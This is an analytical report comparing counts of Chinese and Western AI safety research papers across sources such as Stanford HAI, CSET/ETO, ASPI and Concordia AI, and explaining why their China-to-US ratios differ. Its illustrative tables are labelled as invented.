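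An editor picked these examples rather than sampling them, so they can't show how common a topic is. They do fit a finding from the 2026 edition, reported in the Jewish World Review column, that as AI agents have spread, concern in China has moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The labels in Concordia AI's database could show how far the mix of papers has moved.

### Why the count gives no share

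Calculating China's share of papers would require a count of Western papers selected by Concordia AI's rule. The next table shows how much the share depends on that missing count. It uses the published Chinese figures of 36 and 57 and, for illustration, an assumed 100 qualifying papers released by Western researchers in June 2025. For simplicity, it leaves out joint papers and the rest of the world.

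| Western papers in April 2026 (invented) | Western growth | China's part in June 2025 | China's part in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20% | 26.5% | 32.2% |
| 158 | 58% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 200 | 100% | 26.5% | 22.2% |

China's output grows by 58% in every row, but its share of the total rises in some rows and stays level or falls in others. Its share in June 2025 is just as uncertain. It would have been 11% if there were 300 Western papers at that point, and 55% if there were 30. Concordia AI's figures are consistent with all of these cases.

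We would also expect a young field to grow rapidly, whatever its size. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technical research on frontier safety as having deep roots in the United States and being relatively new in China. If that's right, the American total probably started much higher, and the gap in the number of papers could still be widening despite China's high growth rate. For example, a country that grew by 30% from a base of 100 papers a month would add 30 a month, more than the 21 that China added. But Carnegie gives a judgement rather than a count, so it provides no figures for the table.

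Dividing Concordia AI's 57 papers by another source's count of Western papers would be worse than having no figure. The ratio would compare a narrow definition of safety with a broad one, or hand-picked preprints with conference papers, and would mostly reflect that mismatch.

Concordia AI does compare countries in other work. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The platform allows comparisons between Chinese and American models, but it does not measure who publishes more safety research.

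A Western count by the same rule would be tedious but not difficult. Two people could take one month, such as April 2026, and apply the guide in Concordia AI's database to papers with substantial American or European contributions, putting papers with substantial contributions from both China and the West in a separate group. For the reasons above, one month would give only a rough ratio, and three or four months would give a much better one.

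Even then, a count of papers would probably miss a larger share of Western safety work than of Chinese work. Most of China's key groups are in universities, where researchers have strong reasons to publish papers. The rule accepts preprints but excludes blog posts and reports, where much Western safety work appears.

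## Reading counts of papers at leading AI conferences

Conference counts can apply the same rule to Chinese and Western papers. In the main count, from Stanford HAI, the United States had more than twice as many papers as China in 2024, but China had more than twice as many in 2025. China was gaining on the United States under any reading of these figures. But the American total fell by exactly half in one year while the field grew, and Stanford HAI's explanation doesn't account for that. The 2025 ratio should therefore carry a warning wherever it is quoted.

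### Why count only conference papers

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at a few large annual conferences. A count limited to a fixed list of these conferences covers the same venues every year, so a change of database can't alter the total as it did in ETO's count. Every paper has passed peer review, and three of the largest conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. Papers normally list their authors' organisations on the first page, so researchers should be able to identify a country for nearly every paper. The results also come out quickly. Stanford HAI had figures for 2025 by April 2026, while ETO's data stop at 2024.

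Counts of papers at leading AI conferences omit preprints, reports and workshop papers, and they can also miss work published at specialist conferences. None of the six conferences Stanford HAI counts specialises in computer vision, language or computer security. Stanford HAI says its privacy figures are probably too low because some of that work goes to venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Chinese researchers are strong in computer vision and in attacks on AI models, so leaving out vision and security conferences may lower China's count more than the United States', though nobody seems to have measured this.

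The number of papers accepted by a fixed list of conferences also changes from year to year. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 8,905 papers in 2024 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of 38%. The number of papers on a topic could therefore grow by 25% at these conferences while the topic's share of all accepted papers fell.

### How Stanford HAI finds the papers

Of the six conferences, AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS cover AI in general, while AIES and FAccT specialise in the ethics of AI and its effects on society. Stanford HAI searches their papers for keywords in its four responsible-AI topics, and a paper can belong to more than one topic. The total rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025.

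The method has changed a little with each edition. In 2024, Stanford HAI broke its figures down by topic and conference, not by country. It called the papers "submissions", which could include rejected papers, but the next edition gives the same numbers for 2023 (213 on privacy, 393 on transparency) and calls them accepted papers.

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI added countries, and its staff checked the keyword matches by hand. For the 2026 edition, people checked only the papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model judged the rest from their titles and abstracts. The yearly totals up to 2024 are identical in both editions, so the new check probably affected only the 2025 papers.

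Neither edition's description of the method explains how Stanford HAI credits papers to countries. It seems to use some form of full counting, because the top ten countries in 2025 have 1,811 credits for 1,521 papers.

### The country figures

The next table lists every country or territory in the top ten in either year. A dash means Stanford HAI doesn't give a figure.

| | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
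|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| Germany | 80 | – | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | – | 103 |
| Canada | 55 | – | 54 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | – | 98 |
| India | 42 | – | – |
| Singapore | 39 | – | 112 |
| Japan | 36 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 31 | – | – |
| Australia | – | – | 84 |
| South Korea | – | – | 57 |
| Italy | – | – | 29 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

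In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI also counted 298 papers from Europe as a whole for 2024, slightly more than from China. In 2026, it reported that European output had fallen in both 2024 and 2025, but gave no new total.

Stanford HAI charts each country's output for the years before 2024 without printing the numbers. Its totals for 2019 to 2024 are 3,158 papers for the United States and 1,100 for China. Subtracting the 2024 figures gives each country's total for 2019 to 2023.

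| Years | Edition | United States, share of papers | China, share of papers | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 2025 | 79% | 26% | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 52% | 21% | 0.40 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 62% | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 26% | 53% | 2.06 |

Between the two editions, the American count for 2024 rose by 18% and the Chinese count by 20%, although the total number of papers stayed the same. Stanford HAI must have found more affiliations or changed how it credits countries. Because both counts rose by nearly the same proportion, the ratio hardly changed.

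The choice of years matters far more. Adding the 2026 edition's figures to the total for 2019–2023 gives about 3,670 papers for the United States and about 1,970 for China, a China-to-US ratio of 0.54. Depending on the years counted, the same source can support either "the United States has published nearly twice as many papers as China" or "China publishes twice as many as the United States".

### Whether China really overtook the United States in 2025

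Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp, but consistent with China's lead in overall AI publication volume and citation share", and its *Inside the AI Index* (2026) also reports that China leads in both. But China already led in volume in 2024, producing 17.8% of the world's AI papers to the United States' 7.3%, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), an investor newsletter article from CIW. That year the United States had more than twice as many responsible-AI papers as China at these conferences. China's lead in volume makes it plausible that it could be ahead in responsible-AI papers too, but doesn't explain a fivefold change in the ratio between the two countries' counts within a year.

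The fall in the American count is harder to believe than the rise in the Chinese one. If all six conferences grew as fast as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and American organisations kept their share of accepted papers, responsible AI's share of American work must have fallen by nearly two-thirds in one year. Alternatively, the American share of accepted papers fell sharply. Either would be a major event in the field. China's 812 papers also exceed the 732 combined credits of the six Western countries in the 2025 top ten.

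A few technical explanations can be tested against the published numbers:

- **A switch to crediting only one country per paper.** This would lower the count of any country with many foreign co-authors. But the ten leading countries' credits then couldn't exceed the number of papers, and in 2025 they do.
- **The new language-model check.** It would have had to reject American papers and accept Chinese ones on a huge scale while leaving the total on a normal path.
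- **A change in the mix of topics.** Security and safety made up 35% of all topic labels in 2024 and 37% in 2025, and the other three topics moved by less than two percentage points each.
- **Missing affiliations.** These could lower the American count, but they would have to be concentrated among American papers, and they wouldn't explain why China's count rose so much.

The 2025 figures would fit the earlier trend well if the two countries had been swapped somewhere in the data. The United States would then have 812 papers, 3% more than in 2024, and China would have 394, 22% more. The ratio of Chinese to US papers would be 0.49, in line with its slow rise since 2019.

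Stanford HAI also has a map of totals for 2019 to 2025, and its highest band ends at 3,900 papers. With 394 papers in 2025, the American total would be about 3,670, but with 812 it would be about 4,090, which is off the scale. Any mix-up must therefore have happened in the data behind both the map and the bar chart. These numbers are a reason to check that data, but they don't establish that there was a mix-up.

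The counts for other countries are mixed. Singapore's nearly tripled and Hong Kong's doubled, which suggests a real shift towards Asia, but India and Japan dropped out of the top ten. Also, 394 is exactly half of 788, which is odd but may be a coincidence.

The 2025 ratio depends heavily on which figure is wrong, if either is.

| Assumption about 2025 | United States | China | China-to-US ratio |
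|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures are right | 394 | 812 | 2.06 |
| China's is right, and the American count stayed level | 788 | 812 | 1.03 |
| China's is right, and the American share stayed at 62% | 938 | 812 | 0.87 |
| The two figures are the wrong way round | 812 | 394 | 0.49 |

The figures for 2024 also look unreliable. The United States, China and Britain together had 1.19 credits per paper from 2019 to 2023, but only 0.79 for 2024 in the 2025 edition. All three countries' shares fell, with Britain's going from 13% to 5%. Some of this could be real, since other countries were publishing more, but a drop of a third looks more like incomplete affiliation data for the newest year. The upward revision in the 2026 edition fits that explanation. If it is right, missing data may also account for part of Europe's reported decline.

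Conference papers may well print good affiliation data, but a particular count may not have captured it accurately. Someone could check this with fairly little work by taking a random sample of 200 of the 1,521 papers and recording the countries listed on their first pages. If China really has an author on 53% of all 1,521 papers and the United States on 26%, both sample figures should fall within about seven points of those values.

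The 2025 figures have spread without any such check. CIW repeats the 812 and 394 and calls China's jump "a structural shift in research focus". Even if correct, the figures wouldn't show such a shift, because Stanford HAI doesn't give the total number of Chinese papers at these conferences. If Chinese researchers got more papers accepted on every subject, their responsible-AI count would rise without any change in focus.

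### How responsible AI differs from safety

Responsible AI includes some research outside safety and leaves out some safety research. Stanford HAI divides it into four topics, one of which is "security and safety". In 2024 it defined that topic to include protection against threats, misuse, unreliability and the possible dangers of advanced systems, which covers a good deal of frontier AI safety research. In 2025 the topic had 641 papers, compared with 462 on fairness, 405 on transparency and 248 on privacy.

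The keywords matter more than the definition because a paper has to match at least one to be counted. Stanford HAI searches for "safety", "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and "adversarial attack", but not for "alignment", "reward", "deception" or "jailbreak". It also searches for "fraud detection" and "cybersecurity", which often refer to using AI to protect something else, and "causality", which is a large field of statistics. The later checks should remove many papers that match by accident, but they can't add relevant papers that the keywords missed.

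Five invented papers show how the categories differ.

| Paper | Responsible AI | Safety, broad sense | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to train a hospital's model without exposing patient records | Yes | Usually no | No |
| A model that spots credit-card fraud | Matches a keyword, so it depends on the check | No | No |
| An audit of a small hiring model for racial bias | Yes | Yes | No |
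| Red teaming of a leading chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An experiment on whether a leading model hides its goals, with none of the keywords | No | Yes | Yes |

The wider category could help or hurt China in the comparison, depending on how each country's papers divide among the topics, but Stanford HAI doesn't publish topics by country. Security is the topic most likely to help China, since ETO's China-to-US ratio is 1.48 in adversarial machine learning but only 0.57 in safety. There is less evidence about fairness and privacy.

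The next table shows how removing a topic could change the revised counts for 2024. For illustration only, it assumes that China contributed to half of the 186 privacy papers and the United States to a third. It assumes that China contributed to an eighth of the 408 fairness papers and the United States to three-quarters. It also treats each paper as belonging to only one topic.

| Topics included | United States | China | China-to-US ratio |
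|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 788 | 322 | 0.41 |
| Without privacy | 726 | 229 | 0.32 |
| Without fairness | 482 | 271 | 0.56 |
| Without privacy or fairness | 420 | 178 | 0.42 |

Removing privacy lowers China's standing, removing fairness raises it, and removing both leaves the ratio almost unchanged. Dividing the topics differently would give other results. A responsible-AI ratio can therefore be higher or lower than a safety ratio, and similar values wouldn't show that the two measure the same thing.

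### Safety papers at three conferences since 2019

Stanford HAI's appears to be the only conference count that separates Chinese from Western work in this area. The 2026 study that sorted ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers with a language model does not break them down by country, but it shows how fast a narrower kind of safety research has grown. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers (4.2%) as frontier safety and misalignment research. The next table lists the study's yearly figures beside Stanford HAI's totals, which cover six conferences instead of three.

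| Year | Frontier safety papers | Part of all accepted papers | Responsible-AI papers (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 644 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,521 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers in this sense grew 83-fold, while Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers grew 4.6-fold. The difference comes mostly from the definitions. Fairness, privacy and attacks on image classifiers were established subjects by 2019, and Stanford HAI found 162 papers on security and safety alone that year. The language model classified only nine papers from 2019 as safety papers, partly because it had separate classes for reliability and for fairness. The 83-fold increase reflects the arrival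 of a new kind of research and would greatly overstate the growth of safety research in the broad sense.

The narrow class also differs from Concordia AI's frontier category. The largest subject in the narrow class is interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by methods for training aligned models, with 457. Concordia AI excludes interpretability work on small models, but the narrow class may include some because the language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, which often omit the size of the model studied.

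The study's counts by organisation don't compare countries, because they come from searching the papers for a prepared list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. But only about 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to anyone on the list. In 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954, or 16%, and the other 84% could be from Chinese or Western institutions, such as Tsinghua or Stanford.

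The list of papers is public, though, so anyone could add the authors' countries and compare Chinese and Western output under a single narrow definition of safety. Neither Stanford HAI nor Concordia AI provides such a comparison.

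## Reading counts of single subfields in think-tank studies

A country's share of AI safety research is an average of its shares in each subfield, and China's share differs greatly between subfields. China publishes more than the United States on attacks against AI systems, but in a 2022 CSET study of interpretability (research into how models work internally), it was well behind the United States and the European Union. China's overall share therefore depends on how much of each subfield a study's definition of AI safety includes.

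### How the mix of subfields changes a share

Suppose safety research has only two subfields, attacks and interpretability. Country A has 40% of the papers on attacks and 10% of those on interpretability, while Country B has 20% and 25%. Three counts use different definitions, and each includes 10,000 papers. All these numbers are invented.

| Papers on attacks | Papers on interpretability | Country A's share | Country B's share | A-to-B ratio |
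|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 34% | 21% | 1.62 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 22.5% | 1.11 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 16% | 24% | 0.67 |

Each share is a weighted average. In the first row, attacks make up 80% of the set, so Country A's share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Country A leads by more than half under the first definition and trails by a third under the last, although neither country's research has changed.

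The mix of subfields can also create a false trend. If the first counter repeats the count some years later and finds 8,000 papers on each subfield, Country A's share of the total falls from 34% to 25%. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that Country A was losing interest in safety, even though its share of each subfield had not changed. Concordia AI's set of Chinese papers, where alignment is the largest topic, has a different mix again.

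### Finding subfields through citations

CSET's 2022 study used the Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters by the citations between them. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), a later CSET study, explains that a paper must cite or be cited by at least one other paper to be placed in a cluster. A cluster can include relevant papers that a keyword search would miss because they use unexpected words.

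Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, shows how this works. In one of the papers that introduced the idea, researchers altered photos of a school bus and a white dog so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and an image classifier labelled both "ostrich". Some researchers call these inputs "evasion attacks" instead. A search for "adversarial example" would miss a paper that uses only that term, but the paper probably cites the same early work and so falls in the same cluster.

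Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in three areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They narrowed the map down in four steps.

1. They listed keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" (which matches any ending) and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift", a robustness problem, because researchers use the phrase all over machine learning.
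2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This left 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and discarded those on other subjects, such as spelling correction. This left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped any cluster where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight, with 15,197 papers.

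The next table combines the clusters in each area. The percentages of relevant papers are averages of the study's estimates, weighted by cluster size.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers | United States, China and the European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% | The United States clearly ahead of China, with both growing fast from 2018 to 2020 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% | The United States first, the EU a close second, China much further behind |
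| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 72% | The United States first, the EU second with little recent growth, China third after strong growth from 2015 to 2019 |

Toner and Acharya don't print paper counts by country. They plot yearly output as lines on a chart and describe the countries' order in words, so the study gives no China-to-US ratio. Anyone who quotes an exact national share from it either measured the share off a chart or took it from another source.

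The contrast between robustness and interpretability is useful even without numbers. The same people used the same method and database for both, so a difference in method can't explain why China did better in one than in the other. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have encouraged interpretability research. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 refers to a person's right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed their data, and researchers may have expected such explanations to become a legal duty for AI systems. Toner and Acharya offer no similar explanation for China.

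They also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. CSET still had access to the Chinese database CNKI at the time, so this is some evidence against a large, separate body of safety research in Chinese. But the check was informal and doesn't show how many Chinese-language papers were already in the eight clusters.

### What the clusters missed

The reading in the last two steps kept most irrelevant papers out, but the 40% threshold also removed some relevant ones. The five interpretability clusters that did not meet it contained roughly 530 relevant papers by the study's estimates, compared with about 4,200 in the two that did. So the threshold excluded about 11% of the relevant papers in the shortlisted clusters.

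One rejected cluster covered language processing and included work on how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya judged only 16% of it relevant but called that estimate especially tentative. A new study would probably treat this topic differently, because researchers now put a lot of effort into understanding what happens inside language models. The most-cited paper in the two accepted clusters is about image-recognition networks. China's weak position in 2022 is therefore poor evidence about its interpretability research today.

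The reward-learning results are even more dated. All three clusters were mainly about robots and people, and researchers did much of the work for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making a robot respond better to its user. Toner and Acharya found the area an awkward fit. The estimates of relevance are also inconsistent. For one cluster, the main text gives 81% and the appendix gives 56%. With the appendix's lower figures, the average for reward learning falls from 72% to 63%.

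The count left out most work on the risks of very advanced AI. That work was grouped with philosophy and futurism in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers, which the study describes only in an appendix.

The study is also hard to repeat. New papers cite old ones, which changes the links, so CSET periodically has to redraw the map. A major update in August 2021 replaced all eight clusters before the study came out, and Toner and Acharya could only list the closest matches. The Emerging Technology Observatory now builds the map from text similarity as well as citations. A rise in a country's share between an old cluster and its successor could come from the redrawing alone.

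At CSET, Toney and Probasco say that clusters find related papers better than keywords do, but Aiken and colleagues caution that clusters don't correspond neatly to topics and vary in how well they work for searching.

There is good evidence that keywords can mislead. Toney and Probasco followed the successor to the largest robustness cluster and checked how many of its papers used any of 13 words associated with trustworthy AI, such as "robustness" and "security". The share rose from 25% to 57% as the cluster grew rapidly from about 2017. A count based on those words would have made the growth look about 2.3 times as large as it was, and would still have missed 43% of the papers at the end.

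### Attacks on AI systems since 2019

The Emerging Technology Observatory published much newer figures for adversarial machine learning in 2026, when it added a page on the topic to its Research Almanac. Like the Almanac's other pages, it covers 2019 to 2024.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8,984 | 6,064 |
| Global share | 27% | 18% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 105% | −9% |
| Citations per article | 25.9 | 43.3 |
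| Top-cited papers | 1,084 | 854 |
| Share of top-cited papers | 32% | 26% |

China publishes more articles than the United States, both overall and among the most-cited 10%, but its lead is smaller there. About 14% of American articles are in the most-cited 10%, compared with 12% of Chinese ones. The American articles in that group average 226 citations, and the Chinese ones average 129.

If each country's output changed by a steady percentage every year, China published about 1,020 articles in 2019 and 2,080 in 2024, while the United States went from about 1,060 to 960. China would have started nearly level with the United States and ended with more than twice its output. Some of the American decline may be due to 2024 articles that had not yet been recorded, but even if the true count were 5% higher, output would still have fallen by about 4%.

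These estimates don't match the 2022 study, in which the United States was clearly ahead in robustness up to 2020, most likely because ETO's topic is much wider. By the same estimates, China and the United States together had about 4,300 credits in 2019 and 2020 alone, while the three robustness clusters held 6,154 papers from all countries and years.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) probably uses its generous standard for academic subjects here, which counts an article towards its three best-matching subjects. According to ETO's documentation, software finds these by comparing each article's text with Wikipedia text about each subject. Aiken and colleagues add that narrow subjects are scored within an article's leading broader fields. This method ranks subjects against one another but sets no minimum score, so an article can count towards a subject it matches only loosely.

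The list of companies suggests that some matches may be loose. State Grid, China's electricity network operator, is ninth with 36 articles. It may well study attacks on the models it uses, but some of these articles could be about using AI to protect the power grid, which isn't AI safety research in ETO's sense. Reading a random sample of the Chinese and American articles would show how common such mismatches are.

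The split between China and other countries is also more even among companies than among universities. ETO puts Microsoft first with 140 articles, followed by Tencent (128), Alibaba (125), IBM (120) and Google (109). But the ten most productive organisations and the ten with the most top-cited papers each include only one from outside China, Singapore's Nanyang Technological University.

China leads the United States but not the West as a whole. The United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and Canada have 10,254 credits between them, compared with China's 8,984. Joint papers inflate the Western figure, so the actual paper counts could be close.

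### An Australian count of highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker allows a cleaner comparison between China and a group of Western countries. In the "Adversarial AI - reverse engineering" category of ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023), China accounted for 30.9% of highly cited research from 2018 to 2022 and the United States for 25.1%, a ratio of 1.23.

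ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) describes how the institute gets such figures. ASPI searches Web of Science for papers on a technology, keeps the most cited 10% from each year, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. If an author lists two institutions, each receives half of that author's share.

The credits for each paper add up to one, so adding countries' shares together doesn't count a joint paper twice. ASPI did this for the members of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, and got 33.7%. So China was ahead of every other country but slightly behind these three combined.

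Counting only highly cited papers leaves out the other nine-tenths. India has 12% of all articles on ETO's page but only 5% of the top-cited ones, so it would look like a minor producer in ASPI's tracker. Such counts measure influential research and shouldn't be used to measure total output.

ASPI's ratio of 1.23 is close to the 1.27 that ETO's figures give for top-cited papers, even though the two use different databases, years and ways of dividing credit. This agreement makes it more believable that China leads in influential work on attacks. The match may be partly coincidence, since China was gaining over the period and ETO's data run two years later.

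Rankings of institutions are less stable than national shares. Seven of the ten leading institutions in ASPI's category were Chinese, but the University of California, whose campuses ASPI counted as one institution, came first. ASPI has since started counting the campuses separately, which would lower their rank without affecting the American share.

No newer percentage for adversarial AI seems to be public. The category was still in use in a later edition, since Capital Brief listed it among the technologies in which Australia ranked in the top five. In 2026, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* reported that China led in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021–2025 and that its share of highly cited research had risen in all of them. China very likely still leads in adversarial AI.

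ASPI selected the category for its relevance to defence. Much of this research can count as military technology in one study and safety research in another, because a method for fooling an enemy's image classifier also tests whether a classifier is safe to use.

### What adversarial research does to the safety ratio

The China-to-US ratio in the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) figures is 0.57 for safety as a whole and 1.48 for adversarial machine learning. The two sets of articles overlap, but ETO doesn't publish by how much. The next table uses three possible values for the overlap, assuming for simplicity that it is the same for both countries. For each value, the table shows the safety ratio after removing all the adversarial articles, and after adding all those that the safety count leaves out.

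| Part of adversarial articles already in the safety count | Ratio without adversarial articles | Published ratio | Ratio with all adversarial articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

A definition that included all of this work would put China much closer to the United States, though still behind it in each of these cases. China could rank ahead if the overlap differed between the countries. In the extreme case of no overlap for China and complete overlap for the United States, the ratio would be 1.33.

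The column without adversarial articles matters more to anyone interested in alignment or interpretability. The larger the overlap, the more of China's published safety total is research into attacks, and the fewer articles it has on other safety topics. At 50% overlap, about two-thirds of China's safety articles would be about attacks and defences, compared with about a quarter of America's.

Counting privacy papers would also shift a wider total towards China. ETO's page on AI and information privacy lists 1,781 Chinese articles and 1,255 American ones, a ratio of 1.42. Stanford HAI's inclusion of privacy favours China if papers at the leading conferences follow the same pattern, but nobody has shown that they do.

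CSET's open data would be enough to measure the overlap, because it includes each publication's leading research fields as well as its topic labels, as Aiken and colleagues explain. Someone could match the safety labels with the adversarial machine learning ones, add the authors' countries from OpenAlex, and replace the table's three guesses with a measured figure for each country.

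## Setting the estimates side by side and explaining the gaps

China-to-US ratios in the published counts run from 0.30 to 2.06. Differences in the subjects and periods covered can account for most of that range, but not for the highest figure, which Stanford HAI gives for 2025 and which may be a mistake.

The table has a row for each count, or edition of a count, that has its own figure for China. CSET's 2022 study of three subfields has no row because it shows national output only as lines on a chart.

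| Count | Years | Definition | Papers searched | Crediting rule | China | United States | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory, first summary | 2017–2022 | Safety, broad sense | English-language articles | Full | 12% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, second summary | 2018–2023 | Safety, broad sense | English-language articles | Full | 12% | 30% | 0.40 |
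| Emerging Technology Observatory, online table | 2019–2024 | Safety, broad sense | English-language articles | Full | 6,772 | 11,829 | 0.57 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, adversarial machine learning | 2019–2024 | Attacks and defences | English-language articles | Full | 8,984 | 6,064 | 1.48 |
| ASPI, adversarial AI | 2018–2022 | Attacks and defences | Most-cited 10% in Web of Science | Fractional | 30.9% | 25.1% | 1.23 |
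| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2019–2024 | Responsible AI | Leading AI conferences | Not stated, seemingly full | 1,100 | 3,158 | 0.35 |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2025 | Responsible AI | Six AI conferences | Not stated, seemingly full | 812 | 394 | 2.06 |
| Concordia AI, 2024 edition | April 2023 – May 2024 | Frontier safety | Hand-picked papers and preprints | Substantial Chinese contribution | About 130 | Not counted | Unavailable |
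| Concordia AI, 2026 edition, as given by EconoTimes | April 2026 | Frontier safety | Not stated by EconoTimes | Not stated by EconoTimes | 57 | Not counted | Unavailable |

### Where the counts agree and differ

Over any period of several years, American organisations have published more than Chinese ones on safety as a whole, according to all three ETO editions and Stanford HAI's total for 2019 to 2024. China is second among individual countries in both series. Europe as a group was ahead of China in ETO's second summary, with 18% of articles to China's 12%, and narrowly ahead in Stanford HAI's first figures for 2024.

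Chinese output has also grown faster than American output. From 2019 to 2024, ETO's count grew 365% for China and 66% for the United States. Stanford HAI's ratio of Chinese to American output rose from 0.33 for 2019–2023 to 0.41 for 2024.

Both counts of adversarial research put China ahead, so the United States doesn't lead in every part of the field. The number of Chinese safety articles nearly doubled across the three ETO editions, but China's share of the world's safety papers was 12% in each, so it isn't clearly rising.

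The counts also differ on whether China or the United States now produces more AI safety research. ETO's growth rates suggest that Chinese output was between 70% and 100% of American output in 2024. Stanford HAI's figures put it at 41% in 2024 and 206% in 2025.

### How much each explanation could account for

Five differences between the counts might explain the gaps. For each one, the next table gives the comparison that comes closest to isolating its effect on the ratio.

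| Possible cause | What is compared | Ratios | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of definition | ETO's safety count alone, and with all its adversarial and privacy articles added | 0.57 and 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Mix of subfields | ETO's safety and adversarial counts | 0.57 and 1.48 | 2.6 |
| Choice of venues | Stanford HAI and ETO, both for 2019–2024 | 0.35 and 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Years covered | The first and last years of ETO's current edition (estimates) | 0.30 and 0.85 | 2.8 |
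| Papers with no known country | ETO's count as published, and with 15,000 missing articles split evenly (an invented case) | 0.57 and 0.74 | 1.3 |

The last column shows the size of the gap, and the cause named in each row may explain only part of it. The causes overlap, so multiplying the factors together would be wrong.

### Breadth of definition

Widening a definition changes the ratio only if the added papers are split between the two countries differently from the original ones. ETO's pages on adversarial machine learning and on privacy both have more Chinese articles than American ones, so adding them raises China's total relative to the American one. The figure of 0.92 assumes that no article is on more than one of the three pages. Some certainly are, and if the overlap is similar for both countries, the true figure is lower. Even this much wider definition would then leave the United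 States slightly ahead.

Narrowing the definition could have a larger effect, but nobody has published an American figure to go with Concordia AI's Chinese one.

Changing the definition of safety research can also reverse conclusions about which companies do it. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that China's leading AI companies published relatively little on frontier safety, unlike their American counterparts. But in ETO's broad count, Tencent has more safety articles than Meta, and the three leading Chinese companies together match Google. Both findings can be right because a company can publish a lot on bias and robustness without studying the risks of its most capable models.

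Two counts with the same label can also differ in breadth. *Responsible AI: Portraits with Intelligent Bibliometrics* (2024) ranks institutions by their number of papers on responsible AI, the label Stanford HAI also uses. Xidian University in Xi'an is second with 156 papers, and two other Chinese universities tie for ninth with 105 each. None of the three is among ETO's ten leading organisations for safety. A likely reason is that the responsible-AI ranking includes more technical work on privacy and security, though a list of institutions isn't enough to confirm this.

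### How small frontier work was within the broad count

The effect of breadth on volume is much easier to measure, because Concordia AI and ETO both count Chinese papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports an average of nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the six months before its release in May 2024, or about 180 a year.

ETO counts 6,772 Chinese safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 1,100 a year. The yearly rate of frontier papers is 16% of that average. But Chinese output was far lower in some of those years, so 2024 is a fairer comparison. If output grew steadily, it would have reached about 2,100 articles in 2024, and the frontier rate would be 8% or 9% of that total. Other plausible growth paths give 7% to 10%.

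In the seven months before that, Concordia AI counted an average of 6 frontier safety papers a month, a rate of 72 a year. ETO's count implies perhaps 1,570 Chinese safety articles in 2023, so frontier work was then closer to 5% of the total.

These percentages compare the sizes of two sets of papers, and some papers in the smaller set may not be in the larger one. Concordia AI includes preprints that ETO may list without a country, and ETO's classifier misses about a fifth of safety papers. Concordia AI also requires a substantial Chinese contribution, while ETO counts a paper as Chinese if it has even one author from China. These differences are unlikely to overturn the result. Even if Concordia AI had found only half the qualifying papers, frontier work would still have been about 17% of the estimated total for 2024.

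Roughly nine-tenths of the Chinese safety research counted in the ETO figure cited in early 2024 was probably outside frontier safety. That portion was mostly work on subjects such as robustness, explainability and bias in smaller or older systems.

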